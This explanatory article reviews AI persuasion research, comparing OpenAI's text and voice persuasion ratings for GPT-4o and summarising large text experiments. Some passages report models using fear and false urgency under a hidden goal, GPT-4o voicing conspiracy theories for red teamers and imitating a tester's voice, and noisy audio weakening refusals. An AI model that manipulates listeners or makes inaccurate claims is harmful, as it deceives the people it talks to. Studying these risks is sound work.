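# Real-time voice as a channel for AI persuasion, and whether text persuasion scores apply to it

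## What a persuasion score measures and what changes when a model speaks

AI persuasion is the study of how much the output of an AI model, usually a large language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT, changes what people believe or do. It matters partly because campaigns, advertisers, charities and fraudsters can all use chatbots, and one chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once. AI developers also test for persuasion before they release a model. The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating severe risks from its models, included persuasion as a risk category, and Google DeepMind has tested its Gemini 3 Pro model for harmful manipulation.

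Most of this testing happened in writing. People read a model-written article or chatted with the model by typing. The same companies now offer models that hold live spoken conversations. A developer who has a text persuasion score (an effect measured with written messages or typed chat, or a risk rating based on one) therefore has to decide whether it also applies to the voice product. That depends on what the score measures and on what changes when a conversation moves from one modality, the form in which a message travels, to another.

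### How a persuasion experiment works

The largest study so far is a good model of the method. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant first rated their agreement with a set of political statements. A computer then assigned people at random to a treatment group, whose members chatted with a model under instructions to argue for a particular stance, or to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end:

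$$\text{persuasive effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average attitude after the exchange, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for a new tram line before and after chatting with a model (the numbers are invented). For a random half, the model argues for the tram; the rest chat with it about cooking. Both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the tram group averages 58 and the cooking group 51, so the persuasive effect is 58 − 51 = 7 points. The tram group's full 8-point rise would overstate the effect, because 1 point came from something that happened to both groups, perhaps answering the same question twice. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation.

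The rating before the chat isn't strictly necessary, but it makes the estimate much more precise. Researchers usually bring it in through a regression, which in its simplest form is

$$Y_{\text{after}} = \alpha + \beta\,Y_{\text{before}} + \tau\,T + \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for the rest, $\varepsilon$ is what the other terms leave unexplained, and $\tau$ is the persuasive effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for the issue, the number of conversations a participant has already had, and the individual persuader and participant. If the tram ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 500 people, the 95% confidence interval without adjustment extends about 3 points either side of the estimate. Adjusting for the first rating narrows that to about 2 points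 if ratings before and after correlate at 0.8. An experiment of this size could therefore easily miss a one-point gap between voice and text.

The score also depends on what the control group did. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, an advantage of 41%. That implies roughly 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. If the message had been the control, the same conversation would have scored about 3. Some studies use a persuasive control like this, and others compare the model with a human baseline, the effect that a person achieves in the same task. Studies also measure different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria for comparing models with people, and they measured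 attitudes, intentions, compliance and how persuasive participants thought a message was. The score also depends on timing, and most studies measure it minutes after the chat. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A persuasive effect measures only how far people's views move, so a model that presents sound evidence and one that invents a statistic could both score 7 on the tram line.

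Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, unlike persuasion by reasons they can inspect. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) similarly defines rational persuasion as relying on relevant facts and sound reasoning, and manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information. It also distinguishes outcome harm, such as someone ending up with a bad investment, from process harm, which occurs even if the attempt fails.

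How often a model uses manipulative tactics and how many people it persuades need to be measured separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and in another it was given a hidden goal but no such instruction. On policy topics, 30.3% of its replies in the first condition contained at least one of the tactics, against 8.8% in the second, but the two versions did not differ detectably in how many people they persuaded. A low persuasion score is therefore no evidence that a model isn't trying to manipulate people. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, though the model may have turned to fear with people who were already resisting.

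Akbulut and colleagues worked only with text, and counted tactics by having another language model read the replies. The same method applied to a transcript of a phone call would detect the words "you must decide today" but miss an alarmed tone of voice.

### Two ways to build a model that talks

Real-time voice is spoken conversation in which the model answers about as fast as a person would and the user can interrupt it. In a comparison of ten languages described in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer was 208 milliseconds, with Japanese speakers at about 7 and Danish speakers at about 469. GPT-4o can respond to speech in as little as 232 milliseconds and takes 320 on average, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024).

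Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's Voice Mode took an average of 2.8 seconds to reply with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) attributes the delay to a pipeline of three models. One transcribed the user's words, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third read the reply aloud. Only text passes between the stages of such a pipeline. According to *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on speech modelling, emotion, speaking rate and prosody (the pitch, pace, loudness and rhythm of speech) therefore cannot influence the language model. For example, a sarcastic "oh, great" reaches the model as the same two words as a sincere one.

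GPT-4o is a speech-to-speech model. It takes in and produces audio directly, so it can hear a hesitation and answer in a softer or brighter voice. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes OpenAI's later GPT-Live as full-duplex, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time. When a question needs deeper reasoning or a web search, GPT-Live hands the work to a separate model such as GPT-5.5 and keeps talking. This makes it unclear what "the text score" of a voice product would be, because one model may supply part of the argument and another the voice.

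Most practical spoken dialogue systems still use pipelines, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), although the delays of the separate stages add up. The pipeline that Yang, Fujita and Sudo (2026) built in *DuplexCascade* exchanges speech in small chunks and can listen while it talks, so pipelines need not be slow or strictly turn-based. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, still includes a pipeline, alongside GPT-Live and a single speech model, as an option for companies that want to inspect the text before the system speaks it.

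Many studies of "voice AI" used pipelines, so they tested a text model's words in a synthetic voice. They can't show what a model might do if it could hear that a listener is wavering. But a pipeline keeps its text model's full ability to argue, and *TASTE2* describes it as still an open question whether models trained on speech and text together keep that ability. A pipeline could therefore understate or overstate how persuasive a speech-to-speech product would be.

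### What changes along with the voice

Moving a conversation from text to speech changes at least six things at once. The discussion below covers how each change could plausibly make a model more or less persuasive, before considering any evidence.

- The model delivers fewer words per minute. Throughput is the amount of content that a persuader delivers in a given time, and typed AI has an enormous amount of it: in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, such a reply takes about two minutes to say, and few people would sit through it without interrupting. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, as text experiments suggest, this should lower the effect.
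- The words acquire prosody. A warm or confident delivery could make an argument more convincing. A flat or badly timed one could make it sound like a script.
- There seems to be somebody there. That could raise trust and make it feel rude to disagree. It could also remind people of a sales call.
- Turns are quick. A model can meet an objection the moment the user raises it, and the user has little time to think of another. The user can also cut an argument off halfway, though, while in a typed chat the whole reply arrives regardless.
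- There is nothing to reread. A weak argument may slip past a listener who would have caught it on the page. By the same token, a strong argument with three figures in it may simply not stick.
- The user speaks instead of typing. Talking takes less effort, so people may disclose more about what they think and why, and a persuader can use that. Saying an opinion aloud may also commit them to it more firmly, which would make them harder to move.

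An experiment that compares a voice product with a chat window changes all six factors at once. A null result could mean that none of them matters, or that slower delivery cancelled out the benefit of a likeable voice. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can change the factors separately, for instance by making the voice warmer without shortening the replies. Researchers can also separate some of them by playing a recording to one group and giving another the transcript. This keeps the words constant but removes the conversation.

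### Three meanings of "the text score applies"

Some safety results carry over from text to speech almost unchanged. OpenAI converted its written safety tests to audio with a synthetic voice, played them to GPT-4o, and graded transcripts of the answers. The model avoided unsafe content 99% of the time in text and 100% in audio. Transcripts work for this test because whether a model refuses a request depends on the words it produces. They can't show whether a persuasive effect also carries over, because that effect is a change in the listener.

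The claim that a text persuasion score "applies" to a voice product could mean any of three things, and people who make it rarely specify which.

The most demanding claim is that the effect is the same size, so a model that moves people 9 points in text also moves them about 9 points in speech. A weaker claim is that models rank in the same order, so the most persuasive model in text is also the most persuasive in speech, even if every effect is larger or smaller. The last claim is that the text and voice results fall on the same side of a risk threshold. This is often what a developer most needs to know. For example, under the rules OpenAI applied to GPT-4o, the company could deploy only models it rated "medium" risk or lower with safeguards in place.

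These can come apart, as the invented scores below show for three models and a risk threshold of 7 points.

| Model | Text | Speech, first scenario | Speech, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |

In the first scenario, speech reduces every effect by a third. The models keep their order, but model B drops below the threshold. In the second, A and B swap places, but every model stays on the side of the threshold where its text score put it. The closer a text score is to the threshold, the smaller the change in effect needed to move the model across it. GPT-4o was close to the threshold, since its text rating only just reached "medium".

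Even when every conversation is typed, the ranking of persuasive approaches can change with the outcome measured. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type by how much each raised support for a petition and by how many extra people it got to sign. The correlation between the two was 0.05. Sampling noise probably accounts for some of that, because it pulls any such correlation towards zero. But in a second experiment, which compared eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. Since rankings can change with the outcome measure alone, there is no reason to assume that a ranking from text will hold for speech.

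When the threshold depends on a human baseline, the human has to switch to speech too. The expert debaters who competed against AI by keyboard averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write them, or some 34 words a minute. A person can say 54 words in a little over 20 seconds. Because speech makes the model slower and the human faster, a model could keep most of its persuasive effect and still lose its lead over people.

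## OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice in 2024

In August 2024, OpenAI published separate persuasion ratings for GPT-4o's text and voice in the model's system card, a safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model. OpenAI rated text a medium risk, by a narrow margin, and voice a low risk. It tested the two on different questions and against different human competitors, so the results can't show that speaking made GPT-4o less persuasive.

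### What "low" and "medium" meant

The ratings follow a scale from the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which OpenAI released in December 2023. The framework dealt with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. Its four categories were persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

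OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast, is normally rare because it takes a lot of human work. A model that could match a given kind of human persuasion could produce it at almost no cost. The framework therefore defines each level by comparing the model with something that people already produce or do.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
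|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to "reading a low-quality article" | Such articles are very common and have little impact |
| Medium | Comparable to "typical human-written content", such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or to a one-to-one conversation with a typical, randomly assigned person | The model would significantly help biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams, much like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
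| High | Comparable to "a country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Strong enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

The scale contains no numbers, and OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. It also leaves a wide gap between a low-quality article and a reputable op-ed, so it's unclear whether a model with two thirds of the effect of a typical person in conversation would rate "low" or "medium". For GPT-4o, OpenAI set the thresholds before running the experiments, which is good practice because it stops a company from moving them after seeing the results. But the text of the card doesn't give those thresholds, so an outsider can't check how the measured effects became ratings.

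A model's overall rating was the highest it received in any category. GPT-4o rated low in the other three, so the text persuasion test alone made it a "medium" model, one step below the level that would have blocked its release. Persuasion no longer counts toward a model's rating. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI began handling such risks through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

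### GPT-4o's writing against professional articles

In the text test, OpenAI compared how articles and chatbot conversations by GPT-4o and articles by professional writers affected participants' opinions on political topics. Overall, the AI was not more persuasive than the professional writers' articles, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at twelve. Its chart has panels for abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, each with liberal and conservative results. The twelve comparisons are probably these three topics multiplied by two political sides and two AI formats. The labels don't make clear whether "liberal" refers to the participants or to the position the article defended.

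How impressive three out of twelve is depends on what OpenAI counted as doing better. Suppose it counted every case in which the AI's average effect was higher, however slightly. If GPT-4o and the professionals were equally good, the AI would be ahead in about six comparisons, and the chance of it leading in three or fewer would be about 7%. Three wins would then be a slightly poor result. Suppose instead that OpenAI counted only statistically significant wins, using the usual 5% test. Two equally good persuaders would then produce about 0.3 such wins for the AI, and three or more would happen by luck only about 0.3% of the time. In that case GPT-4o really did beat professional writers on some topics. (Both calculations treat the comparisons as independent. They probably aren't quite, since the AI article and the chatbot seem to have faced the same human article.)

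The "medium" rating is reasonable on either reading. Under the framework, it requires only persuasiveness comparable to typical human writing, so GPT-4o didn't have to be more persuasive than the professional articles, which are a fairly demanding standard for human writing.

The chatbot results have a different problem, which is that no human in the text test chatted with participants. A chatbot, unlike an article, can respond to what a reader thinks, so any advantage it had over a professional article could partly come from the conversation format. In later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was more persuasive in typed conversations than in short messages.

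### GPT-4o's voice against human voices

OpenAI changed its method for voice. It measured participants' "hypothetical party preferences" and measured them again in a follow-up survey one week later. Participants either listened to an audio clip or had a spoken conversation of several turns. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's clips to human-made clips, and conversations with GPT-4o to conversations between two people.

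More than 3,800 people took part, all in US states with safe Senate races. A state qualified if the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball all rated its race "Likely", "Solid" or "Safe" for one party. OpenAI doesn't say why it chose these states, but it presumably wanted to avoid influencing a close race in an election year. After the follow-up survey, it also played participants clips that argued for the opposing side.

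The web version of the card prints eight effect sizes without saying which is which, but the accompanying text makes it possible to match them. According to OpenAI, AI conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations, and AI clips had 78% of the effect of human clips. The four immediate figures are 5.74%, 8.85%, 6.08% and 7.82%, and these pairs reproduce both ratios:

$$\frac{5.74}{8.85} \approx 0.65 \qquad\qquad \frac{6.08}{7.82} \approx 0.78$$

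OpenAI also reports the AI's one-week effects in its text, as 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips. These match the first and third figures in the second row, so both rows evidently list their figures in the same order.

| What participants heard | Immediate effect | Effect one week later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
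| Clip voiced by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Clip made by a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o trailed the human in both formats, and by more in conversation. People were about 13% more persuasive in conversation than in a clip, while GPT-4o was about 6% less persuasive in conversation. That is surprising given how much conversation helped the same model in the later typed experiments. GPT-4o may have been worse at live spoken argument than at delivering a prepared case, or the clips may have contained more argument. But the difference between GPT-4o's two formats is only a third of a percentage point, so it may well be noise.

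Most of the effect disappeared within a week. GPT-4o's conversations kept about 14% of their initial effect and human conversations about 20%. The clips with opposing arguments can't have caused the drop, because participants heard them only after answering the follow-up survey.

### How precise the voice results are

The text of the web page and the OpenAI PDF doesn't give the number of people in each group, a confidence interval for any effect, the survey question, the length of the clips and conversations, or the number of people who returned after a week. It also doesn't describe the control group or identify the human speakers, who could have been trained campaigners or other participants. An AI effect two thirds as large as the human speakers' would be more worrying if they were trained campaigners.

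A rough calculation gives some idea of the likely uncertainty. Suppose OpenAI divided 3,800 people evenly between the four conditions and a control group, which makes 760 per group. Suppose also that it measured party preference on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. The 95% margin of error on the difference between any two groups would then be

$$1.96 \times 25 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{760}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

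The human lead was 3.1 points in conversation, just outside that margin, and 1.7 points for clips, inside it. Under the same assumptions, the 65% ratio for conversation could be anything from about 40% to 92%, and the 78% ratio for clips anything from about 50% to 112%. So the data would support the claim that GPT-4o was less persuasive than a person in conversation, but wouldn't rule out that its clips were slightly more persuasive than the human ones.

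These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If participants also stated a preference before listening, and OpenAI adjusted for it, the margin could fall to about 1.5 points, and both human leads would exceed it. If participants instead simply chose between two parties, and OpenAI made no such adjustment, the margin would be about 5 points, and neither lead would exceed it.

The one-week results are weaker. All four effects are less than 2 points from zero, so with a 2.5-point margin none would be distinguishable from no effect, and any dropout would widen the margin. The −0.72% for AI clips therefore isn't good evidence that the clips backfired. Saying that AI conversations had 46% of the human effect after a week (0.82 divided by 1.78) also makes little sense, since both effects could easily be zero.

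Despite these gaps, the voice test was a serious experiment. It measured changes in real listeners, included live conversation, compared the model with a person in each format and checked whether the effect lasted. The immediate results point the same way in both formats and are reasonable evidence that GPT-4o's 2024 voice was no better than a person at changing political preferences by speaking. They don't show whether the same model would have done better by typing.

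### Why the two ratings can't be compared

Testing whether voice makes a model more or less persuasive requires randomly assigning people to speak or type with the same model about the same issue, then asking everyone the same question. OpenAI reports no such comparison. Participants in the text test gave opinions on topics such as abortion, while those in the voice test gave party preferences. A voter's preferred party is plausibly harder to change than their view of the minimum wage, which would make voice look weaker, but a "hypothetical" preference might be easy to change. An effect on one of these outcomes cannot be converted into an effect on the other.

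The human baselines also differed, which could have produced different ratings even if GPT-4o had been equally persuasive in text and voice. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a conversation with the model moves people 6 points in either form, a professional article moves them 6, and a conversation with a person moves them 9. The model would then match the article in text, which fits "medium", but have only two thirds of the person's effect in voice, which might rate "low".

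The text test compared the chatbot with a fixed piece of human writing. The closest equivalent in the voice test is to compare GPT-4o's conversations with the human audio clips, which gives 5.74 divided by 7.82, or 73%, instead of the 65% from the comparison with human conversations. Using fixed human content would therefore have narrowed the gap without closing it. The remaining difference between the ratings could come from the change in the outcome measured, the quality of the human material, chance or the voice itself.

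OpenAI concludes at the top of the card that GPT-4o's voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". This follows from the results if it refers to the overall rating, which was the highest of the individual ratings, so adding a "low" for voice to a "medium" for text left it at "medium". But the experiments don't support the conclusion if it means that people are no more persuadable when GPT-4o speaks to them.

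The "low" rating was also narrow because both persuasion tests were about politics. In an illustrative scorecard, OpenAI had listed other things a persuasion evaluation might measure, including charity donations, whether people would install a browser extension, whether a phishing email could get employees to hand over their login details, and whether the model could talk OpenAI's own staff into running code with a hidden backdoor. One proposed test involved a long-running conversation with a digital "friend". The system card's persuasion section covers none of these. This omission matters for voice because the framework mentions scams in its reason for the "medium" threshold, and a live voice would clearly be useful to a telephone scammer. A small effect on party preference is little help in estimating how many people would read out a bank code to a convincing caller.

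No outside group appears to have checked the persuasion results. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Today (2024) that an internal team had created the preparedness evaluations. The card does include other tests by two outside organisations. METR tested how well GPT-4o could carry out tasks autonomously, and Apollo Research tested abilities relevant to scheming, such as reasoning about itself and about what others believe.

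### False claims in an emotional voice

Some of OpenAI's outside testers were the people most worried about GPT-4o's voice. OpenAI recruited more than 100 red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, and they tested successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. The first ten tried single exchanges with an early version, and by the final phase 65 testers were holding real-time conversations through the iPhone app.

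The red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI pointed out that text models had the same weakness. But the testers were concerned that such claims might persuade more people or do more harm in audio, especially if someone told the model to speak emotively or emphatically.

OpenAI replied by citing its persuasion tests, in which GPT-4o had scored no higher than medium in text and no higher than low in speech. These results are relevant because an extraordinarily persuasive voice would probably have done better against human speakers. But they don't address the red teamers' specific concern, which compared a false claim in an emotional voice with the same claim in writing. OpenAI had compared how a model's voice and human voices affected party preference, and its description doesn't indicate that the model told lies or spoke with unusual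 emotion. A direct test would have presented the same false statement in writing, in a flat voice and in an emotional voice, and measured how many people believed each version.

The card doesn't show how hard OpenAI tried to make the voice persuasive. In the framework, OpenAI had promised to test models in their "worst known case" form, with tailored prompts and extra training for the misuse in question. It reports using various methods to draw out GPT-4o's abilities, "including custom training where relevant", but doesn't specify what it did for voice. If the model spoke in its default friendly tone, the test would show what an ordinary user might encounter, but a campaign or fraudster who spent a week refining the delivery could get a different result.

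Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI treated spoken delivery as a risk in its own right. It restricted erotic and violent speech partly because such content may be "more evocative or harmful" when spoken than when written. It also warned that a human-like voice could lead people to trust the model too much or rely on it emotionally. OpenAI considered the idea that delivery can increase harm plausible enough to restrict some kinds of content, but its persuasion tests did not examine it. None of this shows that an emotional voice makes false claims more believable.

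### Refusals, where OpenAI did compare text with audio

OpenAI ran a controlled comparison of text and voice for refusals, but not for persuasion. In its converted safety tests, it gave the same model the same requests in each modality and graded the responses the same way.

GPT-4o's safe rates were nearly identical in text (0.99) and audio (1.0), and it avoided refusing harmless requests at similar rates (0.89 and 0.91). The second measure is a useful check because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. Among the more serious categories, the safe rate differed most for non-violent illegal activity, at 0.97 in text and 1.0 in audio. It was 1.0 in both for extremist propaganda, violent crime and self-harm instructions.

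The OpenAI PDF contains conflicting figures. Its appendix agrees with the web page, but the table in its main text gives lower safe rates, 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio. The version of the card OpenAI posted in October 2024 has the same lower figures in that table. The text doesn't explain the difference, which changes whether audio looks slightly safer or slightly less safe than text. But the gap between text and audio is at most two percentage points either way, so the conclusion that refusals mostly carried over still holds.

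This result may not extend to other abilities. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's medical knowledge in writing, it noted that further work was needed to find out whether the transfer seen for refusals also applied to medical knowledge. The same caution makes sense for persuasion, which also depends on how the listener reacts.

Refusals may carry over less well outside the laboratory. The test prompts used a clear synthetic voice, and OpenAI acknowledged that real users differ in intonation and emotion and may have background noise or other people talking around them. It also found anecdotal evidence that poor audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions while the model was speaking weakened its safety behaviour. Because interruptions are normal in real-time voice, a score from clean, uninterrupted prompts could slightly overstate how reliably the model refuses in real use.

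For these converted tests, OpenAI generally scored only the words of GPT-4o's spoken answers. It judged the sound itself only where necessary, mainly to detect unauthorised voices. In one recording from testing, GPT-4o shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice resembling the red teamer's. A transcript would show the outburst but not the change of voice. OpenAI therefore built a separate classifier that checked the audio output and blocked any voice that didn't match the chosen preset. In the company's internal evaluation on English conversations, the classifier caught every deviation, and 96% of the conversations it flagged contained real ones.

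OpenAI applied no comparable classifier to tone, so its grader would have missed a dubious claim that GPT-4o delivered in a completely certain tone. *Towards Probing Speech-Specific Risks in Large Multimodal Models* (2024) describes test material that isolates this problem. Each sentence seems low-risk on the page and is paired with two ways of speaking, one harmless and one that makes the sentence risky. To give an invented example, "I'm sure you'll do the right thing" could be encouragement or a threat. Both versions contain the same words, so a grader given only transcripts has to score them the same. Three expert annotators filtered the handwritten examples, and GPT-4 then generated more.

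The persuasion test didn't have this weakness, because its participants heard GPT-4o speak. The 5.74% and 6.08% therefore include any effect its tone had on their preferences. But the test couldn't separate the effect of the tone from that of the argument, and it didn't measure whether the model used its voice to frighten or pressure anyone.

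## Text experiments that trace AI's persuasiveness to the amount of information it delivers

OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o changed people's opinions, but it didn't try to find out why. If models persuade through the volume of facts they deliver, the slower pace of speech should reduce their persuasiveness more than if they rely on a few well-chosen arguments. The largest text experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the volume of facts is the reason, although other results from the same period are not fully consistent with this, and none of these experiments tested models that spoke.

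### AI against debating champions

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting data), with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with an AI or a person, without being told which. The researchers instructed the AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

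The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics for everyone, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost to the AI by 4.6 points.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
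|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching improved their results by about 1 point, which could be chance. The last row of the table compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, which puts their deficit before coaching at 6.0 points. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

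### Slowing the AI down to human speed

To find out how much the AI's long, near-instant replies mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI with targets of 51 words per reply and 92 seconds to respond, close to the debaters' length and speed in the first experiment.

The delay was easy to impose, since the software could simply hold each reply back for a randomly varying time. The length was harder, because models only loosely follow an instruction to write a given number of words. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

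$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the word target for day $t$, $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average, $p_t$ is the share of planned conversations already collected, and $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average length so far. Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring its final average to 51. In practice, the constrained AI's replies averaged about 55 words.

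With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI with these limits was also 4.2 points less persuasive than the same AI without them (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Both versions averaged about six and a half exchanges, so shorter conversations can't explain the loss.

When the AI was constrained, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much, and the constrained AI seemed more human. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

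This experiment is the best available evidence that throughput matters, but it changed the length of the replies and the waiting time together. Someone who waits a minute and a half for three sentences may get bored or annoyed, and that alone could make them harder to persuade. A voice model would give short answers without the wait, so it might lose less than 4.2 points.

The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their facts more carefully, or perhaps something besides the number of facts made the human conversations persuasive.

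### More claims and less accuracy

The 2025 study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had already suggested that information was important. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models one of eight persuasion strategies. A model told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than this simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

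The researchers then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the claims in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models that received their final training from commercial developers.

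These are correlations between conditions, and a straight line probably overstates the effect of each extra claim when a model already makes many. At 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the constrained AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points in the later experiment, but the effect fell by only 4.2. The two studies may have counted claims differently, but diminishing returns make sense, since the fifth fact in favour of a policy is likely to add more than the thirty-fifth. If so, a voice model that makes fewer claims could limit its loss of persuasiveness by dropping its least useful facts first.

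Models that gave more information were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive, though. Telling a version of Meta's Llama model to fabricate information made it slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. It seems more likely that models start making mistakes when they try to supply more facts.

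People may not notice when a persuader's claims are false. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Results that don't fit neatly

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether telling a model to use more information makes it more persuasive, and found that it depends on the model. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, chatbots argued about raising the US federal minimum wage and about whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Some chatbots received only an instruction to persuade, while others received a prompt to use more information. In the first experiment, this was the prompt that had worked best in the 2025 study.

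The information prompt gave no clear advantage overall. The table shows the results of the second experiment, measured as the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The drop for GPT is more convincing than the gains for Claude and Grok. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the information prompt in the first experiment, falling from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Claude and Grok each gained less than 1 point in that experiment, well within the margin of error.

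Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Conversations with more explicit sources, evidence and numbers didn't produce more attitude change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association with attitude change. This doesn't show that such suggestions persuade people, because a chatbot may suggest phoning a politician only once someone already sounds convinced. The ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, and a conversation can contain many factual claims without citing a source or a number, so the results don't refute the claim-counting studies. They do show that pushing a model to be more informative can backfire.

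Facts clearly mattered when GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model then tried to talk them out of it. Different groups talked to versions of the model with one feature changed. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale with the standard version, but by only 3.8 points when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

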